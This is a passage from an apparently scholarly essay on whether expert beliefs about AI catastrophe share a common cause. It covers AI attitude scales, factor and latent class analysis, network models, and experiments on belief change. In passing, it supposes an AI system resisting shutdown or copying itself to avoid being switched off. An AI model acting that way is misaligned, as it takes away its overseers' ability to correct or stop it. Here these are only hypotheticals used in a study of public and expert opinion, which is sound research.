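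This answer also changes the theory, because fear of AI and fear of nuclear war no longer support each other. Both now follow from a third belief, which is their common cause. Someone who has held that belief for decades and applies it to every danger that people control has something very like a disposition. The main difference is that the belief is a claim about how governments and companies behave, so news that the major powers had signed and kept a treaty on dangerous viruses should lower all three estimates at once.

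## Do attitude scales measure one disposition or several?

If one disposition produces several beliefs about AI, a single latent variable should account for how people's answers correlate. Psychologists have tested how many latent variables various AI attitude scales need, with differing results. Some report one attitude that runs from dislike to enthusiasm, some report hope and fear as two attitudes, and one widely used scale divides anxiety about AI into four dimensions.

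### How factor analysis works

In an invented example, 300 people rate six statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three are hopeful, such as "AI will improve medicine", and three are fearful, such as "AI is dangerous". The researcher reverses the scores on the fearful statements and calculates the correlation between every pair. Any two statements of the same kind correlate at .64, but a hopeful and a fearful statement correlate at only .32.

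The researcher then has to decide how many factors are needed to account for these correlations. A computer finds the combination of the six answers that captures the most variance, then the combination that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The amount each combination captures is its eigenvalue, on a scale where a single statement counts as 1. Here the eigenvalues are 3.24, 1.32 and four of .36. A common rule of thumb keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, since the others capture less variance than a single statement does. A stricter check, parallel analysis, compares the eigenvalues with those from random answers. If 300 people answered at random, the two largest would be about 1.2 and 1.1. Both rules therefore keep two factors.

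The correlations fit exactly if each statement loads .8 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at .5. Two statements of the same kind then correlate at .8 × .8 = .64, and two of different kinds at .8 × .5 × .8 = .32. The method produces only numbers, so the researcher reads the statements and names the factors "hope" and "fear."

This procedure is exploratory because it uses the data to determine the number of factors. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies the factors in advance and checks how closely the correlations they imply match the observed ones. With a single factor in the example, the best loading is .67 for every statement, which implies a correlation of .45 between every pair. That is .19 too low for pairs of the same kind and .13 too high for the other pairs.

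Researchers summarise such misses with fit indices. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical size of a miss, here .13, and values up to about .08 are acceptable. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) also takes account of how simple the model is:

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(N-1)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $\chi^2$ measures total misfit. The degrees of freedom, $df$, are the number of correlations minus the number of quantities the model estimates, and a correct model has a $\chi^2$ of about $df$. An RMSEA up to .08 is adequate. The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of misfit that a model $M$ removes, compared with a baseline model $0$ in which all the items are unrelated:

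$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

A CFI above .90 is acceptable and one above .95 is good.

In *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Arees, Guntín and colleagues (2025) gave a 20-item scale to 644 Spanish adults and tested a one-factor model of the answers, which clearly did not fit. The model had 170 degrees of freedom (190 correlations minus 20 loadings) and a $\chi^2$ of 2,251, so the RMSEA was √((2,251 − 170) / (170 × 643)), or .138. The CFI was .630.

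Whether a model fits can depend on how it is estimated. Rózsa and colleagues fitted a two-factor model to 704 Hungarians' answers on the same scale. One estimation method gave a CFI of .951 and an RMSEA of .058, which indicate acceptable fit. A closely related method, applied to the same model and answers, gave .892 and .099, which indicate poor fit. Rózsa and colleagues reported both results but relied mainly on the first method, partly because the scale's original validation had used it.

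### The main scales

The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), by the psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, has 12 positive items and 8 negative ones. They recommend against adding the positive and negative scores together. *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* notes that they first used the scale with only 100 people.

The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) has five items, which *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* lists. Two measure acceptance (trusting AI, and expecting it to benefit humankind). Three measure fear: "I fear artificial intelligence", "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind" and a statement that AI will cause many job losses. A person's fear score is the average of the three, so someone who is sure about job losses and dismisses extinction can get the same score as someone who believes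 the reverse.

Stein and colleagues built ATTARI-12, the scale behind their personality results, to measure one attitude. They thought the GAAIS and ATAI separated two ends of the same spectrum, and that other scales covered only the negative end. Their 12 items cover thoughts, feelings and behaviour, with two favourable and two unfavourable items for each.

The shortest scale, AIAS-4, measures one attitude because Grassini (2023) removed the item that did not fit. *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)* reports an initial test of five statements on 230 British adults. Four were favourable, such as that AI will improve the respondent's life, and these correlated with each other at .63 to .77. The fifth, "I think AI technology is a threat to humans", correlated with them at only .15 to .34 after reverse-scoring. Parallel analysis suggested two factors. Grassini dropped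 the fifth statement, thinking that people might have misunderstood it or that it measured fear instead of general attitude. The remaining four items needed only one factor, which also fit a new sample of 300 Americans (CFI .999). The final scale is very consistent but has no item about danger.

The table gives each scale's reliability, or how consistently the items in a score go together.

| Scale | Items | Factors | Reliability | Sample |
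|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS | 12 positive, 8 negative | 2 | .88 and .83 | 100 people |
| ATAI | 2 on acceptance, 3 on fear | 2 | .65 and .66 | A German sample |
| ATTARI-12 | 6 favourable, 6 unfavourable | 1 | .93 | 490 American crowdworkers |
| AIAS-4 | 4 favourable | 1 | .90 | 230 British adults |
| Threats of AI (TAI) | Threats from four kinds of AI function | 4 | Acceptable | 891 people |
| AI Anxiety Scale | 21 on anxiety | 4 | .95 | Chinese music students |
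| Fears Towards Generative AI | Fears only, from a pool of 37 | 1 | Strong | 303 people |

*A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters* reports that the ATAI figures come from the scale's original German sample. Both figures were .77 in the larger survey in *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*. By the standard formula for reliability, the average correlation among the three fear items was about .53 in that survey, compared with about .39 in the original sample.

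High reliability does not show that a scale measures one thing. The six invented statements would have a reliability of .83, although it takes two factors to explain the correlations among them. Grassini's five-item version also had a reliability of .83, even though it included the statement about threats.

Fear of AI can itself divide into fears of different things. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) separates the threats people see in four classes of AI function, and tests its scale on lending, hiring and medical treatment. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* describes the AI Anxiety Scale as measuring separately anxiety about learning to use AI, losing a job to it, its risks to society, and human-like machines. *Born to Fear the Machine?* uses a robot scale that separates personal unease ("Robots scare me") from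 worry about what robots will do to society. That distinction matters for experts, who may feel no unease about the systems they work with and still expect bad outcomes from them.

However, *Scale Development and Predictors of Fears Towards GenAI* (2026) reports a single factor for fears that range from unemployment and inequality to the loss of human autonomy, which is the fear on this scale closest to loss of control. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* asks about loss of control more directly, with three items on fear of a "cybernetic revolt", and separately measures anxiety about jobs and about dealing with AI. But its questionnaire measures fear, and someone can think a revolt likely without feeling afraid, or fear it while thinking it very unlikely.

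### Structures that did not survive translation

Spanish data supported the GAAIS's two factors only after Arees and colleagues changed the scale and the model. With the original 20 items, the CFI was .851 and the RMSEA was .082. Removing four items and letting three pairs of similar items correlate beyond what the factors explain raised the CFI to .926 and lowered the RMSEA to .069. The Chinese version that Qi and colleagues used keeps only 15 of the 20 items. GAAIS scores from different countries are therefore not all averages of the same questions.

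The items that fit badly also show what the factors leave out. Among the Hungarians, the statement that AI makes many errors loaded only .13 on the negative factor, and the statement that organisations use AI unethically loaded .32. The Spanish team removed both statements. Someone who thinks AI makes many mistakes may consider it overrated rather than frightening. The statement that AI can perform better than humans loaded only .24 on the positive factor, probably because people who fear AI can agree with it too. Beliefs about how capable AI is bear directly on timing and control, but they don't clearly belong to either hope or fear.

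ATTARI-12 changed more in translation. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, gave a Chinese version to 920 undergraduates, whom they split at random into two halves. Parallel analysis suggested two factors in each half. The six unfavourable items loaded on one and the six favourable items on the other, whether they concerned thoughts, feelings or behaviour. A model with separate factors for thoughts, feelings and behaviour failed because those factors correlated at more than .98, too closely to tell apart. In the confirmatory analysis, the favourable and unfavourable factors correlated at .47 in one half and .61 in the other.

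### Two attitudes or two kinds of wording?

Li and colleagues think the students organised their views of AI into positive and negative feelings. A habit of agreeing with every statement could also explain the result, because it can by itself make one attitude look like two.

Write $\theta$ for a person's attitude to AI and $a$ for their habit of agreeing, and suppose the two are unrelated. After the researcher has reversed the unfavourable items, the answers are

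$$x_{\text{favourable}} = \lambda\theta + \gamma a + \varepsilon, \qquad x_{\text{unfavourable}} = \lambda\theta - \gamma a + \varepsilon$$

The reversal changes the sign of $\gamma a$, so two items worded in the same direction correlate at $\lambda^2 + \gamma^2$, and two worded in opposite directions correlate at $\lambda^2 - \gamma^2$.

In the invented example, these were .64 and .32, which makes $\lambda^2$ .48 and $\gamma^2$ .16. A model with two attitudes that correlate at .5 implies the same correlations among the six statements as a model with one attitude plus a habit of agreeing, so no fit index can distinguish the two models.

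The usual test is a bifactor model, in which every item loads on a general factor and some items also load on an additional factor, unrelated to the general one. To test for a wording effect, researchers assign the items worded in one direction to the additional factor, often called a method factor. Stein and colleagues fitted several such models to responses from their 490 Americans. A single factor gave a comparative fit index of .85. Adding factors for thoughts and feelings raised it only to .89, but adding a factor for the six unfavourable items raised it to .98. The general factor accounted for 79% of the variance the items shared, and the wording factor for 21%. They concluded that the scale essentially measures one attitude.

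The Chinese result may be much the same pattern as the American one, with the factors named differently. If one attitude and a habit of agreeing produce two apparent factors that correlate at $r$, the habit accounts for $(1 - r)/2$ of the common variance. Correlations of .47 and .61 would require 27% and 20%, close to the 21% in the American sample. The correlation of .48 between the factors in the Spanish GAAIS would require 26%. But Stein and colleagues could equally have called the wording factor in the American sample "fear", because it covers the same six items as the negative factor in the Chinese one, and all six are unfavourable in content as well as wording.

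Item wording does not always matter. *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad* reports that, in a 12-item version for generative AI given to students, adding a wording factor did not significantly improve a model that already separated the content facets. For those students, favourable and unfavourable answers were close to two ends of one scale.

Another test is whether hope and fear relate differently to other things. If they are opposite ends of one attitude, anything that correlates with one should correlate about as strongly with the other, in the opposite direction. This roughly holds in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* (Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues, 2026), where 205 German-speaking adults completed a scale of attitudes to AI in psychotherapy. Scores correlated at .45 with acceptance of AI on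 the ATAI and at −.38 with fear. By contrast, in Hungary, people who used AI more often scored higher on the positive items (.48) but only slightly lower on the negative ones (−.14). The Hungarian result favours two attitudes, though a habit of choosing high answers could also contribute, since people with that habit might overstate how often they use AI.

Some evidence that seems to favour two attitudes is also compatible with a single attitude. In *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*, acceptance of AI predicted acceptance of language models, and fear of AI predicted fear of them. The Spanish sample showed a similar pattern. Positive GAAIS scores correlated at .66 with acceptance on the ATAI and negative scores at .80 with fear, while the mixed pairs correlated at only .37 and .46. A habit of agreeing with statements would also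 produce this pattern, because acceptance statements are favourable on every scale and fear statements are unfavourable.

Makers of scales could settle the matter by separating content from wording, adding reassuring statements about danger, such as "AI is safe", and doubtful statements about benefits, such as "AI will do little good". "AI is safe" should load on the same factor as "AI is dangerous" if hope and fear are separate attitudes, but with "AI will improve medicine" if the split comes from a habit of agreeing. The scales in the table don't allow this test, because their statements about benefits are favourable and their statements about danger are unfavourable. The *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, which began with 96 items and 604 Americans, also ended up with one set of eight positive items and another of eight negative ones.

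### Sorting people instead of statements

Latent class analysis looks for groups of people rather than groups of statements. It assumes that everyone belongs to one of $K$ hidden classes, and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer. If a share $\pi_k$ of people belongs to class $k$, the probability of a whole set of answers $y_1, \dots, y_J$ is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_J) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(y_j \mid k)$$

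The product means that answers are unrelated among people in the same class. This corresponds to the assumption that beliefs are uncorrelated among people with the same level of a disposition.

Rafe and colleagues applied the method to nine questions answered by 5,255 adults in a nationally representative Pew Research Center survey of August 2024. Six asked how concerned people were about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. The other three asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough. The analysis produced four classes.

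| Class | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread widely, with about half not too concerned or not at all concerned; 44% more excited than concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about all six; 46% distrust AI with important decisions |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about all six; 68% distrust it |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about all six; 79% distrust it |

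The four classes, in the order shown in the table, look like steps from low to high concern on a single scale. Rafe and colleagues instead conclude that Americans form groups that differ in kind, but their method will divide even a continuous scale into classes when it is set to find them.

Two technical results support the same conclusion. The main index for choosing the number of classes kept improving with every class added, up to the limit of seven, as it would if concern varied smoothly. The researchers chose four because the improvement slowed and a fifth class would have contained only 1.5% of people. Answers to 26 of the 36 pairs of questions also stayed related within classes, although the model assumes that none do. The six questions about concerns formed one group with related answers and the other three formed another, which Rafe and colleagues attribute to the two groups' different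 answer formats.

One good reason to think the classes differ in more than degree is that Moderate Skeptics rated AI's driving worst compared with human driving, while the Extreme Alarm class was close to the middle. If the classes differed only in how concerned they were, the most alarmed class would have given the most extreme rating.

Personal characteristics predicted class only weakly, with a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of the share of variance explained) of .025. Men had about twice women's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, and people over 65 had half the odds of people aged 30 to 49. Older people were also less likely to be in the Extreme Alarm class, so they clustered in the middle. Again compared with Concerned Pragmatists, Black respondents had 1.4 times white respondents' odds of Extreme Alarm, Hispanic respondents had 1.6 times white respondents'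 odds of being AI Ambivalent, and independents had twice Democrats' odds of being Moderate Skeptics. Republicans had 1.2 times Democrats' odds of Extreme Alarm, which fits the period before Democrats became the more worried party.

The classes a study finds also depend on the questions it asks. Rafe and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bao and colleagues, which asked 2,700 Americans about benefits as well as risks and found five groups. The second largest, at 28.5%, was "ambivalent". None of the nine Pew questions concerned extinction or loss of control, so we can't tell from the four classes whether people who expect catastrophe form a separate group.

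### From public samples to experts

The attitudes these scales measure are fairly lasting, as a disposition would be. When 150 German students completed ATTARI-12 twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at .80. The attitudes also extend a little beyond AI in general, since American scores correlated at .68 with attitudes to robots and .60 with attitudes to voice assistants, though both are closely related to AI. None of the scales includes statements about war, disease or new medicines, so using a "hope" or "fear" factor to explain beliefs about AI would mean explaining opinions by their own average.

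The scores also poorly predict beliefs about catastrophe. In Grassini's British sample, the expectation that AI will improve one's work shared only about 2% of its variance with the view that AI is no threat to humans. In Hungary, the statement "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people" loaded .58 on the negative factor, so the factor explained 34% of the variance in the answers, compared with 71% for calling AI sinister. The factor mainly measures unease and misses much of what makes people expect a loss of control.

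We don't know whether even these links hold among experts, because the scales were validated on members of the public and students. Only 47 people in the Spanish sample, or 7%, worked or studied in AI, too few to analyse separately. To compare two groups, researchers first have to show measurement invariance, meaning that the items have the same loadings in both groups and that people with the same attitude give the same answers on average. The Hungarian and Chinese teams showed this for men and women. Between science and humanities students, Li and colleagues found equal loadings but a slight difference in answers. AI researchers probably differ from the public much more than these students differ from each other. Asked whether AI might take control of people, a nurse may think of a film, while a machine-learning researcher may think of a system that resists shutdown.

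Field's survey had the right population but can't fill the gap. It had fewer than the 200 respondents that Grassini gives as the usual minimum for a fair factor analysis. Its two clusters also differ in both wording and content, and the wording could matter a good deal. In the American ATTARI-12 data, the wording factor alone added between .21 and .33 to the correlation between any two unfavourable items, and Field linked two statements at a correlation of .25. The effect could be smaller among academics, who may answer more carefully than crowdworkers.

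Testing whether experts' beliefs about catastrophe form one factor would require a scale with several statements on each of the four cruxes, half reassuring and half worried, and at least 200 experts to answer it. With four statements per crux, researchers could compare a model with one factor for all 16 statements to a model with one factor per crux, adding a factor for wording to both. If the crux factors correlated at about .9, they could be treated as one attitude with little loss. If they correlated at about .3, any disposition that produced all four beliefs would have to be weak.

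## How to tell a shared cause from inference

Even if all 16 of those statements loaded on one factor, the answers might still come from inference rather than a shared disposition. A single survey can rule out some versions of each account, but it rarely shows which account is correct.

### The tetrad test

There are three ways to divide four beliefs into two pairs. For each one, the tetrad test multiplies the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other, then compares the three products.

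Suppose a disposition produces four beliefs, which load .8, .7, .6 and .5 on it. Now suppose instead that there is no disposition and people infer each belief from the one before. Someone expects AI soon, so they doubt that engineers will have time to get its goals right. They then doubt that an off switch would work, and so expect governments to lose control. If neighbouring beliefs correlate at .7, beliefs two steps apart correlate at .7 × .7 = .49, and the first and last at .34.

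| Pairs | One factor | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | .56 × .30 = .168 | .70 × .70 = .49 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | .48 × .35 = .168 | .49 × .49 = .24 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | .40 × .42 = .168 | .34 × .70 = .24 |

The one-factor products are equal because each of them multiplies the same four loadings. In the chain, only two of the products are equal.

In the chain, beliefs 1 and 3 are unrelated among people who give the same answer on belief 2, because belief 1 affects belief 3 only through belief 2. In the one-factor example, beliefs 1 and 3 would still correlate at .33 among these people, because belief 2 only partly reflects the disposition that produces all three beliefs.

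Glymour and Spirtes (1988), in *Latent Variables, Causal Models and Overidentifying Constraints*, applied both checks to 799 girls who took the same scholastic test in grades 5, 7, 9 and 11. The three products, calculated from the published covariances, are .58, .48 and .49. A single fixed ability would make all three equal, so it can't be the whole explanation. The products fit a chain in which each score affects the next, but such a chain would also make four of the correlations vanish when an intermediate score is held constant, and those four were between .29 and .38. Glymour and Spirtes concluded that the scores depended on an unmeasured ability that changed from one test to the next.

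The test assumes the relations are roughly linear, and it needs a fairly large sample. By a rough calculation, with a sample the size of Field's (111 people), it would easily detect a chain with links of .7 but have only an even chance of detecting one with links of .3.

It also can't detect the simplest kind of inference, in which one belief leads to all the others. Suppose people's real view of whether AI will have goals influences their views on the off switch, timing and governments, with links of .7, .6 and .5. Their survey answer about goals is slightly unreliable, so it correlates with that real view at .8. The six correlations are then exactly those in the one-factor column, although the "factor" is an opinion about AI rather than a disposition.

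### Networks that look like factors

Beliefs that all influence one another can also produce a one-factor pattern. The best-known demonstration comes from research on intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single general ability. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) compares the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water tend to have more kinds of fish and plants, but explaining this doesn't require a general factor of lake quality, because clean water helps plants and plants help fish.

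In their model, each ability $x_i$ grows towards a limit and gets a boost from the others:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the speed of growth, $K_i$ is the limit that the ability would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}x_j$$

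Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the limit of each ability independently, so that nobody had a general advantage, and let the abilities help one another by setting every $M_{ij}$ to .05. The abilities ended up correlating at about .5, and a one-factor model fitted well. The results looked nearly the same in another simulation, where the abilities did not help one another but their limits correlated at .5, as they would if people differed in one underlying resource.

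The four cruxes could work the same way. Suppose 0 is neutral and each belief settles at the person's starting opinion on that question plus .16 times the sum of their other three beliefs. Even if the starting opinions are unrelated, every pair of beliefs will correlate at .50. A one-factor model with loadings of .71 then fits perfectly, and the correlations pass the tetrad test.

Correlations can distinguish some networks from a shared factor. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that no factor model is equivalent to a network in which abilities help one another in a circle. If four cruxes were linked in a ring, neighbours would correlate more strongly than opposites, so the three products would not all be equal.

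For yes-or-no answers, *Network Psychometrics* (2016) shows that a class of latent variable models and a class of network models borrowed from the physics of magnets assign the same probability to any given pattern of answers. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) adds the possibility that the answers are unrelated in the population but affect who ends up in the sample.

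That possibility matters here because people often choose whether to answer surveys about AI risk. Suppose two worries about AI are unrelated, and that of 2,000 invited experts, 500 have both, 500 have neither, 500 have only the first and 500 have only the second. People with both or neither have a clear position and reply 15% of the time, while the rest reply 5% of the time. The survey then gets 75 replies from people with both worries, 75 from people with neither and 25 from each of the other two groups. The overall response rate is 10%, as in Field's survey, and the two worries correlate at .50 in the replies.

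Psychologists disagree about how to interpret the equivalences. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues that two equivalent models need not be equally plausible, because an assumption that makes sense in one may have no clear meaning in the other. It also proposes a test that compares one-factor models with sparse networks, in which most beliefs don't influence each other directly, by examining how correlations change when researchers hold other answers constant. In a one-factor model, this always weakens a correlation, according to *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp, 2025). *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the two kinds of model as complementary, and keeping statistical models separate from theories about what produces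 the answers.

### Holding a measured disposition constant

Researchers can measure a candidate disposition, such as trust in long arguments, and check whether the beliefs still correlate among people with the same score. The correlations should disappear if the disposition fully explains them, but remain if people infer one belief from another.

The difficulty is that questionnaires measure dispositions imperfectly. Suppose a disposition fully explains a correlation of .56 between two beliefs, with loadings of .8 and .7, and a questionnaire measures the disposition with a reliability of .7. The beliefs then correlate with the questionnaire score at .67 and .59. Holding the score constant leaves a correlation of

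$$\frac{.56 - .67 \times .59}{\sqrt{(1 - .67^2)(1 - .59^2)}} \approx .28$$

Half of the original correlation remains after the scale is held constant, and a researcher could mistake it for evidence of inference. Correcting for the scale's reliability or measuring the disposition in two different ways can avoid this error. Using a scale that mentions AI can cause the opposite error, because holding it constant would also remove correlations that come from reasoning about AI.

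### Unrelated subjects and outside variables

A correlation between beliefs about AI and judgments on other subjects favours a shared disposition over inference only if no more general belief, such as a low opinion of governments, connects the subjects. Researchers should therefore choose subjects that have as little as possible in common with AI and with one another. They should also ask about these subjects before asking about AI, so that thinking about AI does not affect the answers.

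VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, provide a stricter check that works with any outside variable, such as profession, sex or a later event. If a disposition is the only route by which the variable is related to the beliefs, then two groups of people must differ on each belief in proportion to its loading:

$$\frac{E(x_i \mid \text{group A}) - E(x_i \mid \text{group B})}{\lambda_i} = \frac{E(x_j \mid \text{group A}) - E(x_j \mid \text{group B})}{\lambda_j}$$

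A good fit to the one-factor model does not guarantee a single shared cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tested a popular life-satisfaction questionnaire and found strong evidence that a single underlying satisfaction did not account for the questionnaire's link with mortality.

Field's survey allows a rough version of the check. Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.64 points on whether people can always turn AI off, but by only 0.36 on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. If one disposition produced both gaps, and answers to the two statements are about equally spread out, the off-switch statement has to load on that disposition 4.6 times as strongly as the other. No loading can exceed 1, so the statement about drives can load at most .22, which also limits its correlation with any other statement to .22. Field's diagram only draws a line between statements that correlate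 at .25 or more, yet the statement about drives is part of the "uncontrollable agent" cluster. One disposition therefore can't account for both the gaps between professions and the diagram.

This is weak evidence, though, because the group of safety researchers was probably about seven people. With a group that small, the observed result could easily occur by chance even if the true gap on drives were 0.8, and a gap of that size would remove the contradiction.

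### Following people over time

A lasting disposition can't easily explain why one person's beliefs change together within a few months. If people infer one belief from another, someone who becomes convinced in March that AI will have goals should be less confident by June that an off switch would work.

Researchers usually test this by predicting the June answer on the off switch from the March answers to both questions. But a fixed disposition can produce the same result as inference in this test too. Suppose again that the two beliefs load .8 and .7 on a disposition that never changes, and that everything else affecting the answers varies independently from one interview to the next. The March answer on goals will then predict the June answer on the off switch with a coefficient of .42, even after controlling for the March answer on the off switch. This happens because both March answers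 are imperfect measures of the same disposition, so each adds information that the other lacks. Interviewing people at least three times helps, because researchers can then compare each person's answers with that person's usual level.

Such comparisons can give different results from a single survey. According to Grossmann in *How we connect our political beliefs*, the psychologist Mark Brandt finds that the way opinions go together in society as a whole doesn't necessarily match the way individuals connect them.

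Events are another problem, because a single event can change two beliefs without either influencing the other. For example, a news report that an AI system had copied itself to avoid being shut down would be evidence about both its goals and whether it can be switched off. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, call such events "compound treatments" and give them as one reason to prefer randomised experiments.

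### Changing one belief by experiment

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse distinguished two kinds of "constraint" among political opinions. Static constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Dynamic constraint is whether a change in one opinion leads to changes in the others. Beliefs linked only by a common cause have static but not dynamic constraint, so an experiment that changes one belief and then measures the rest can distinguish a shared cause from inference.

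Coppock and Green ran several such experiments. In the largest, participants read one of four newspaper articles, or none, and then answered 16 questions on four subjects. The articles criticised the tax code, the regulation of Wall Street, health care for veterans and government spending on railways. Someone persuaded that the government wastes money on trains has some reason to doubt that it runs hospitals well. The elite sample included congressional staff, journalists and people in finance. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

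| Sample | Average correlation between opinions on different subjects | Effect on the article's own subject | Effect on the other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,001 crowdworkers | .06 | .42 | .004 |
| 2,181 elites | .22 | .22 | .01 |
| 2,524 online panel members | .00 | .245 | −.02 |

Across the three samples, the other opinions moved 1.4% as much as the targeted ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. Interviews 10 days and a month later showed no delayed adjustment.

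These figures are weaker evidence against inference than they seem. Where opinions barely correlate, there is little for inference to explain. The elites' opinions did correlate, and if elites had inferred their other opinions from the one that the article changed, those opinions should have moved about 22% as much. The estimate was 6%, but the interval ran from −26% to 26%, so the experiment can't rule out that inference accounts for the whole correlation.

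Another experiment tested more closely related opinions. Coppock and Green asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question specified employers with deeply held religious convictions, which raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. Answers to four other questions, on same-sex marriage and school prayer, hardly changed, although they correlated with the first at .3 to .7. By a rough calculation, they would have moved by .06 to .14 standard deviations if inference explained those correlations. A repeat with almost 3,000 people gave the same result. However, the added wording changed the question itself, and someone can make an exception for religious employers without changing their mind about anything.

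Coppock and Green also repeated an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, in which people saw a graph of American income inequality. Stretching the vertical axis made the rise look steeper, and the share who believed that inequality had increased went up by 26 percentage points in the original and 23 in the repeat. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by .18 standard deviations in the original and .07 in the repeat, but neither change was statistically significant. The pooled fall is about .10 with a standard error of .06, which is roughly a fifth of the direct effect and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

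#### Why beliefs might not spread

One reason may be that working out the consequences takes effort. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, the write-up of an unpublished experiment, expresses this as a choice. A person has just changed one belief to $\rho_i$ and holds a related belief $\rho_j$. They will search their other beliefs and correct the related one only if

$$\lambda(\rho_i - \rho_j)^2 > ck$$

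Suppose a person corrects an inconsistency between two beliefs when $\lambda d^2 > ck$. Here $d$ is the gap between the beliefs, $\lambda$ is how much inconsistency bothers the person, $k$ is the effort of searching, and $c$ is 1 normally and lower if somebody points out the connection. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $k$ is .09, the person leaves a gap of .2 alone, because $.2^2 = .04$ is less than .09. A hint that reduces $c$ to .3 lowers the effort to .027, and the person corrects the belief.

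The experiment gave 2,414 Americans information about either income inequality or social mobility, and told some of them that experts see a link between the two. The information changed beliefs about its own subject but didn't significantly change beliefs about the other, even among people told about the link. For that group, the estimated effects on the other subject were in the expected direction but very imprecise.

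Social pressure may do more than private reasoning to make beliefs consistent. Coppock and Green found people who said they wanted smaller government but also more spending on education, and told a random half of them about the inconsistency. That half then chose less spending on five other programmes, by .17 and .15 points in two samples on a scale from −1 to 1. Coppock and Green suggest that politicians hold consistent opinions because colleagues and commentators keep correcting them. A safety researcher whose colleagues would question any odd combination of views on AI may be in a similar position. Their beliefs would then go together because of their colleagues' influence, even if they rarely reason from one belief to another on their own.

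#### Evidence that beliefs do spread

Researchers who treat beliefs as a network expect a change in one belief to affect closely connected beliefs more than distant ones. In *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, Brandt and Sleegers simulate people whose attitudes and identities influence one another while outside events also affect them.

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict*, tested this idea in two experiments, each with about 3,000 Americans. They first measured everyone's attitudes, estimated how closely the attitudes were connected, and registered predictions about which would change. In a later session they tried to change attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking in randomly chosen participants. Untargeted attitudes changed too, and those more closely connected to the targeted attitude typically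 changed more.

Coppock and Green mostly looked for effects on loosely related subjects, which may be why they found none. AI cruxes are much more closely related than railways and hospitals are. AI experts have also spent longer working out the connections, so searching for them should take less effort. Both points make it more likely that inference links the cruxes. But a message about one subject is also more likely to contain information about a closely related subject than a distant one, which would produce the same pattern without inference.

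### What studies of AI beliefs can show

The conditional forecasts in the adversarial collaboration record what participants thought would follow from an event, but nobody changed one of those participants' beliefs to see whether their other beliefs changed too. Field's reading experiment was randomised, but its texts hardly changed anyone's answers, and most of the texts addressed several beliefs at once.

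At the Harvard book event, the audience's median estimate of AI risk did rise, from 50% to 70%, after Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares had asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

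The survey offered seven ranges of probability, so the median could only jump from one range to another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Newcomers' answers changed most.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change in estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
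| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 |

People also became more confident, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Those whose estimates rose more tended to gain more confidence (r = .29, or 8% of the variance). Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, not just becoming less sure. But a stirring evening could also have raised both estimates and confidence without people reasoning from one to the other.

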